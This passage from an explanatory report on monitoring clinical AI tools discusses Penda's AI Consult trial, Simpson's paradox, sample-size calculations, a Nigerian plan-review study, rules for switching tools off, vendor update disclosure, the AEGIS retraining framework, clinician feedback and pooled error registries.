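Another, subtler limitation is that withheld cases show only how experts who are used to the AI manage without it. Experts carry over what they have learned from the tool, as Penda's clinicians apparently did when they began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The comparison will understate the tool's benefit if experts have learned from it, and overstate the benefit if they have lost skills by relying on it. Assigning the tool to some experts and not others, as Penda did, largely avoids this problem, although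 colleagues may still share what they learn.

Withholding advice is easiest to defend while its value is uncertain, and urgent warnings should stay exempt.

### The quality study beside the trial

Penda's quality study and the randomised trial tested nearly the same tool in the same network, with only a few days between them.

| | Quality study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
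| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Reviewers' verdicts | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patient outcome | Not feeling better after about a week: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
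| Visits with outcome data | 39% | About 99% |

In both studies, physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes and decisions of those who had it more highly. Neither study found a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes.

The trial's outcome data are much stronger. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians independently judged each reported failure. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

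Several features of the trial could have hidden a real benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and may have exchanged ideas. A configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. The trial began only four days after the quality study ended, so some control clinicians may have kept habits they learned from using the tool during that study.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

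The raw figures are 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 among 4,654 without it, an odds ratio of about 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. NPR reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, and a reader who compared this with the raw percentages might reasonably suspect a mistake.

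The most likely reason for the reversal is that patients were unevenly spread across clinics. Korom and colleagues had split the clinicians in half within each clinic, because the clinics serve different populations. The trial randomised individual clinicians in small blocks, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group:

| Clinic | Patients with the tool | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
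| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |

If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the group with the tool would have had more failures even if the tool helped. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
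| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| **Both clinics** | **44 of 1,400 (3.1%)** | **33 of 1,400 (2.4%)** |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics, so it gives more weight to comparisons within each clinic. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. The model also allows for differences between clinicians, which limits the influence of any one clinician with many patients and many failures. This explanation fits the published figures but has not been confirmed, because the breakdown by clinic lists patients but not failures.

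The adjusted result is the better estimate, and the researchers had planned to adjust for clinics and clinicians. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval extends from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not establish whether AI Consult reduces treatment failure.

### How many patients a modest benefit needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for a tool that checks notes. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be worth having. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% test, a study needs:

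patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 for patients of the same clinician, which raises the requirement to about 16,200 per group, or 32,400 in total. Enrolling that many would take about nine months at the pace of the actual trial.

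Under the same assumptions, a trial of 9,347 patients had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

The true effect could easily be smaller than that. The quality study suggests that AI Consult prevents a treatment error in about one visit in 14. If we guess that one in 50 of these errors leads to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent one failure in about 700 visits, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to roughly 1.86%. Detecting that difference would take about 150,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering.

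### Two panels of physicians in Kano

Reviewers in both Penda studies judged written notes, so the AI may have improved the notes more than the care. The Nigerian study helps test this possibility because some of its reviewers had examined the patients themselves.

Health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on it, and the health worker wrote a revised version. Neither version affected the patient's treatment. An on-site physician then examined and treated the patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also compared the plans for 59 patients, using only the notes and test results.

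| Reviewers and measure | Before AI feedback | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians: any error (59 patients) | 63% | 16 points lower |
| On-site physicians: any error (same 59 patients) | 93% | 4 points lower, within chance |
| On-site physicians: any error (450 patients) | 64% | 1 point lower, within chance |
| On-site physicians: missing medicine | 38% | 2.5 points lower |
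| On-site physicians: tests of little use, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 2.2 more |

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments. They said the tool improved care in 95% of cases and reported an AI error in only 0.5%. Yet 35% of the AI's suggested changes would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so they barely distinguished between the two.

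Laboratory results were mixed. Revised plans dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money, but also one that was positive, because a health worker misunderstood the advice. The plans added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each.

The two panels disagreed mainly about patients with high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians may have doubted that these patients would keep taking the medicine. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the on-site physicians were right just because they had met the patients.

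The study has other weaknesses. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers chose the 59 patients because their plans seemed harmful or had changed a lot, and with so few patients, some of the gap between the panels could be chance. The health workers also knew that they were not treating anyone.

AI Consult is a different tool with different users, so these results do not overturn Penda's, but they make it riskier to rely on note reviews alone. A hospital could repeat the test on a small scale by having a second doctor examine 200 randomly chosen patients and then score the plans. This costs far more per case than reading a file, but it can show whether reviewers who only read the notes score the plans too highly.

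### Whether better scores justify continued use

Supporters of keeping a tool like AI Consult can point out that better decisions are worth having even if a trial cannot detect the benefit. Few people would accept unnecessary antibiotics, for example, just because most patients recover anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston notes that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore have only a small effect on outcomes.

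The tool's language model also cost little, at about four cents per patient, excluding software development, training and coaching. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were prescribed antibiotics costing about 15 cents less, though the researchers added this analysis afterwards. Even so, a small benefit could justify such a low cost.

The opposing argument is that a process score matters only if it reflects something that affects patients. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to write in ways that reviewers and language models score highly. The Nigerian results show how far such scores can differ from the opinion of a doctor who saw the patient. The tool also takes attention, and extra time spent resolving alerts may make the next patient wait longer. Agweyu and colleagues add that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, an effect that neither study lasted long enough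 to measure. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon in Nairobi who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and that oversight has to stay active.

How much a process score should count depends on which errors it measures. A fall in prescriptions of drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy is strong evidence of reduced harm, because the link between those drugs and injury is well established. Reviewers don't need to wait for data on injured babies to confirm it. Longer histories and tidier follow-up plans are much weaker evidence. An institution should therefore report dangerous errors separately from faults in documentation.

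AI Consult has a low cost, leads to better decisions and has shown no safety signal. These seem enough to justify continued use with monitoring, but not to claim that it makes patients healthier. A tool that cost $20 a case, or added ten minutes to every appointment, would need direct evidence of better outcomes.

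## Acting on the findings and sharing them

An alarm on a monitoring chart protects people only if someone then repairs the tool, restricts it or switches it off. These decisions are hard to make well once staff depend on the tool and its vendor is promising to fix it soon, so an institution should settle most of them before launch.

### Who may switch the tool off

ECRI is an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology. In November 2026 its president, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference that health systems should settle one question before they introduce a tool: "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) covers the talk and separates the power to override a tool in one case, the power to suspend it across a unit, and the power to decide that it is safe to restart. Different people can hold these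 powers. Here is an invented plan for a hospital's prescription checker:

| Finding | Who acts, and how soon | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| One credible report of a dangerous recommendation | Duty pharmacist, same day | Switch off that type of advice |
| The error chart reaches its alarm level | Medication safety lead, within three days | Order 100 extra reviews; limit the tool to low-risk drugs |
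| An audit shows too many serious errors | Safety committee, within a week | Suspend the tool or return to the previous version |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Head of IT, same day | Hide the advice and run the tool in shadow mode |
| The vendor says it has fixed the fault | Safety committee, after a new random audit | Restart the tool |

The duty pharmacist should not need permission to suspend the tool, or have to justify a false alarm at length. Restarting it should require more people and new evidence. The manager who bought the tool should probably not chair the committee. A drill also helps, because it may reveal that nobody on the night shift knows where the switch is, or that newer staff have never worked without the tool.

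Switching off a useful tool also causes errors. In Penda's quality study, AI Consult prevented about one treatment error in every 14 eligible visits. The network has roughly 600 such visits a day, so suspending the tool for a week could mean about 300 more treatment errors. A few bad alerts would not justify a suspension, but a fault that regularly produced overdose recommendations would. It is often better to restrict only part of the tool, for example by hiding its advice on infants.

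Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that the AI has read, but the clinician may only glance at it, and the requirement doesn't show how often clinicians catch the AI's serious errors. If a plan relies on experts to catch errors while the vendor works on a fix, someone should measure whether they do.

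### What the vendor has to disclose

Hospitals cannot rely on public sources to learn about updates. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that developers may announce changes in press releases, but nobody had systematically analysed updates across AI medical devices. It also points out that a model that never changes can become unsafe as patients and medical practice change, so hospitals cannot solve the problem by refusing all updates.

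The contract should require the vendor to give notice before any change to the model, prompt, alert threshold or reference documents, and to provide a description of the change and the test results. It should also require the vendor to report serious faults found at other customers. The old version needs to stay available for a few weeks, because the institution can't go back to a model the vendor has retired. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates clinical work, includes similar controls: a log of changes, a way to restore earlier versions, and tests on old cases followed by shadow mode before an update gets more autonomy.

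Hyperscribe's developers rerun their full set of test cases before they release any change, as Shah and colleagues describe. This is good practice, but the results still need some scrutiny. A vendor that uses a model judge to choose between versions may select one that the judge scores highly but that is no better clinically. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans calls for justified reference standards and sequestered test data, but sets no validation thresholds for model judges. They propose that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected this way. A buyer can ask for this evaluation in the contract without waiting for the regulator.

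### AEGIS and its rules for new versions

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), from Sweden's Karolinska Institute, describes a framework that applies preset rules each time a developer retrains a medical model. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the framework supports decisions but has no authority to approve devices.

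AEGIS answers two questions separately: whether the new version is good enough to release, and whether the version already in use is still safe. For the first, it tests the new version on a fixed set of patients that the developer never uses for training. In the preprint's main example, a model that detects sepsis, the software checks these rules in order:

1. Reject the version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
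2. Send it for clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or if checks on fairness and explainability raise a concern.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag. AEGIS checks the version in use by running it on the newest batch of data. AEGIS raises an alarm if sensitivity is below 0.65 or clearly lower than on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

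Afdideh and colleagues simulated 11 versions. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved all of them. The researchers designed the last five to trigger different decisions:

| Version | New training data | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 0.723 | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Approve conditionally |
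| 7 | Ordinary batch | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 severely distorted records | 0.697 | 100% | Approve; alarm for the version in use |
| 9 | Ordinary batch | 0.824 | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 100% | Reject; alarm for the version in use |

The result for version 8 looks like a mistake. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, a larger drop than the one that sent version 7 to review, so the second rule should have stopped it. The preprint reports that version 8 passed every check and doesn't explain why the two versions were treated differently. The rules also don't cover a shift in 80% of the inputs, which is too large for conditional approval and too small for an alarm.

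Version 9 met the rules but might still have annoyed its users. Specificity fell from 0.933 to 0.856, so the share of patients without sepsis whom the model wrongly flagged rose from about 7% to 14%. It still passed because the comparison with the first version covered only sensitivity, and the minimum required specificity was far too low to affect the result.

The margin of 0.015 is also very small. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the first training data (8.8%), about 360 patients in the set had sepsis, and 0.015 corresponds to five or six of them. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs for samples below about 500. They consider their set of 4,067 patients large enough for cut-offs, but sensitivity is calculated only from the patients who have sepsis.

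A second simulation used real differences between brain scans, with a fixed set of 200 patients scanned after treatment. After the developer began adding pre-surgery scans to the training data, later versions outlined tumours better on that type of scan but slightly worse on the fixed set, so AEGIS rejected the last five versions. Rejecting them is right for a hospital that mostly scans treated patients but may be wrong for one that mostly plans operations, so the fixed set needs to be chosen as carefully as the thresholds.

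The approach is worth copying, although these were simulations with illustrative thresholds and nobody has shown that AEGIS makes patients safer. A hospital that buys a language model cannot retrain it, but it can keep a few hundred records that experts have scored, run each new version on them, and decide in advance which results it will accept. It should first try these rules on invented results, which would reveal gaps like the one at 80%. It also needs a plan for cases like version 10, where the new version is unacceptable, the current one is failing, and the only safe choice may be to work without the tool.

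### Showing clinicians how they rank

Experts often ignore a tool that works. When Penda's managers found that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved, they reviewed the alerts and judged them generally sound. They then sent each clinician with the tool their left-in-red rate (the share of their visits in which the last check was still red) and their decile among colleagues. Korom and colleagues report that many clinicians were surprised by their position. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

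Private feedback of this kind is cheap and tells people something they can't easily find out for themselves. It also suited Penda's problem, since the panel in the later trial considered most refusals of red alerts unjustified. But the ranking was only part of the campaign. Respected colleagues coached clinicians every week, training sessions covered real alerts, and managers praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Engineers had also recently made the alerts faster. We therefore can't tell from the study how much the ranking contributed. Another institution could measure its effect by sending ranks to a random half of its experts for two months.

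Ranking clinicians may also do little for those who rank worst. Towards the end of the study, the rate of visits left in red got worse again at the 90th percentile, among the clinicians who left the most. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

The greater danger is that experts learn to satisfy the alert when it is wrong. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 red alerts, of which four are bad:

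| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Good alerts followed | 96 | 94 |
| Bad alerts followed | 4 | 0 |
| Visits left in red | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong responses | 4 | 2 |

A ranks higher but makes twice as many mistakes. If rank affected pay, B would have good reason to start following the bad alerts too.

Chance also moves clinicians between deciles. A typical clinician in the study had about 150 visits a month. Even if every clinician had a true rate of 20%, their monthly figures would mostly range from 14% to 26%, and a tenth of them would still be in the bottom decile.

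Random audits would be a better basis for feedback because reviewers can give credit for refusing a bad alert. Each expert will have too few audited cases for a reliable score but can still learn from them. A clinician might receive three audited cases a month with the reviewers' reasons, including some in which the AI was wrong. Penda's training sessions used examples of clinicians who followed a red alert and improved the patient's care. Adding examples of clinicians who rightly refused one would show that managers want good decisions, whatever the alert's final colour.

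### How airlines handle pilots' data

Airlines have used detailed records of professionals at work for decades. Since 2005, the International Civil Aviation Organization has required operators of large aeroplanes to analyse flight data routinely, and it says that the programmes must be non-punitive. Software compares each flight with preset limits, such as a maximum speed of descent near the runway, and marks any flight that exceeds them.

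In a typical American programme, analysts and managers see the event and the trend across flights, but not the crew's names. Only a *gatekeeper*, usually a pilot from the union, can connect a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper may call the pilots to ask what happened, since the flight recorder may not have captured the reason for a steep approach, such as a late instruction from air traffic control. The airline removes the identifying details after a limited time.

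Pilots accept this for several reasons. The airline and the union agree in writing on who may see what. A 2001 Federal Aviation Administration rule bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots also see the airline change procedures and training in response to the data. If managers used a record even once to discipline someone for an honest mistake, crews would probably become much less open with the gatekeeper.

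A hospital could copy most of this by letting clinicians choose a colleague as gatekeeper. Managers would see figures for each unit, and the gatekeeper would see names and ask about unusual patterns. Penda's leaders, by contrast, used figures that named individual clinicians. This worked for coaching, but staff who trust their managers less might avoid the tool.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Descending too fast near the ground is nearly always undesirable, but leaving an alert unresolved may be the right clinical decision, so the conversation with the expert matters even more. Flight recorders also capture every flight, whereas a doctor who dislikes being monitored can use a private chatbot. And a hospital cannot ignore a doctor who repeatedly dismisses valid warnings and endangers patients. The written agreement should narrowly define when the gatekeeper may report a doctor,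 for example after two outside reviewers have confirmed several serious cases, so that clinicians know the gatekeeper won't pass on ordinary mistakes.

### Why pooling helps, and what gets in the way

Suppose a tool makes a certain dangerous error once in 20,000 recommendations, and a hospital uses it 20,000 times a year. The hospital should expect one such error a year. If an update triples the error rate, the hospital should expect three, but it has about a 40% chance of seeing two or fewer in the following year, so it could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

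Fifty such hospitals together should expect about four errors in a normal month and between 12 and 13 in a month after the update. If they raise an alarm at ten errors in a month, they have about an 80% chance of noticing the problem within the first month, and about 1% of normal months will cause a false alarm. These figures assume that every hospital received the update and finds all its errors.

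Hospitals that combine their error counts first need to define errors the same way. If one counts an unnecessary blood test as an error and another does not, the total would mean little. The hospitals can check by exchanging 50 records and scoring each other's. If one finds twice as many errors as the other in the same records, they need to agree on a definition before they compare their rates.

Differences in case mix are harder to deal with. A trauma centre may have a higher error rate than a rural hospital because its cases are harder, even if the tool works equally well in both. Hospitals can compare similar cases or similar institutions, but this divides the data into smaller groups and loses some of the benefit of pooling. Two hospitals that bought the same product may also use different alert thresholds or prompts, in which case they aren't really testing the same tool.

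Contracts can prevent sharing altogether. A vendor may treat performance results as confidential, forbid customers from publishing comparisons, or keep ownership of the logs. Since 2020, US rules have limited such clauses for developers of certified health record software, but many AI vendors fall outside them. Before signing, when it has the most bargaining power, a buyer should secure the right to share error rates, versions and descriptions of faults.

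### The radiologists' registry

The most developed attempt at pooling is in medical imaging. The American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI in November 2024 and called it the world's first AI quality registry. Participating sites submit the AI's results, patient demographics, examination details, and data from the radiologist's report. Dave Fornell writes in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that the reports are de-identified and that the registry also collects image data in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans.

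According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* page, the registry monitors the imaging equipment, scanning protocols and software version. Sites can compare a product's performance with national benchmarks and with similar facilities, grouped by features such as trauma level and whether they are urban or rural. These comparisons help locate faults. A drop in performance at one hospital may be due to a new scanner there, while a drop everywhere at once probably means the product itself has changed. Fox reports in *American College of Radiology launches AI quality registry* that AI developers can also get performance reports.

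The registry measures *concordance*, or how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report. This takes little extra work because radiologists write the reports anyway, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. Radiologists report 46 of these, and the AI flags 44 of those 46 plus 20 scans without bleeding. They agree on 97.8% of scans, including the four bleeds that both missed. A radiologist who has seen the AI's result may also be more likely to agree with it. A site should therefore add a small random audit in which specialists read the scans without seeing the AI's result or the radiologist's report.

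It is less clear how widely hospitals use the registry. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities have joined ARCH-AI, but that separate programme recognises sites with the right infrastructure for AI. In 2026 the college approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, with steps for facilities to follow, and published the registry's technical framework, according to college news carried by the ICE Community. Radiology has advantages that other fields lack, including standard file formats and a written report for almost every scan. The organisers of a registry for legal advice would first have to agree on what to collect.

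### Incident reports and what they leave out

A registry includes cases in which nothing went wrong, so it has the denominator needed to estimate a rate. Counting incident reports does not give a rate, because a report exists only if someone noticed a problem and described it. Lawyers have a source similar to incident reports in Damien Charlotin's online database, which lists many hundreds of court cases involving material invented by AI. It shows that the problem is recurrent, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound or how many invented citations no court noticed.

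ECRI's reporting network has taken free, confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, it also began asking for reports of suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient (ECRI, 2026). ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they publish a hazard report to warn manufacturers, regulators and other hospitals.

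With the announcement, ECRI released a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These figures are shares of people, so they don't measure how often AI is wrong. Someone who saw one bad output among 10,000 counts the same as someone who saw 500. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 31% would have a margin of error of about eight points. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. The 35% may be the most informative figure, because it suggests that many people responsible for safety have no way of knowing whether their AI tools make mistakes.

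Reports to the FDA are sparse as well. Afdideh and colleagues cite the study of the agency's database discussed earlier, which counted 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. That is little more than one per device, although some devices had not been on sale for long. Gradual loss of accuracy doesn't appear in the count, because drift by itself does "not constitute an adverse event". The low count doesn't prove under-reporting, but older evidence points to it for devices in general. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but staff still have to recognise that a device was involved.

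Incident reports are still valuable because they can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to count. The reporter should include the record's event identifier so that an investigator can see what the AI received and returned. Suppose a doctor reports that an AI scribe wrote "no known allergies" although the patient had never been asked. The hospital can search its other notes for the same phrase, check a random sample of them against the recordings, and estimate how often the scribe makes this error, which routine audits were not measuring.

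ECRI may soon work on this kind of measurement too. Schabacker announced in November 2026 that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to take part. Health Data Management notes that he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He also said that the extended network had begun to receive reports.

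The FDA had asked for public comments on the subject a year earlier. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, supported measuring how AI devices perform in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to 24x7, the association wanted the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to consider the limited resources of rural hospitals and those that serve poor patients. The same concern applies to ECRI's project, because if only large health systems volunteer, it may produce a method that a small hospital without a data analyst cannot use.
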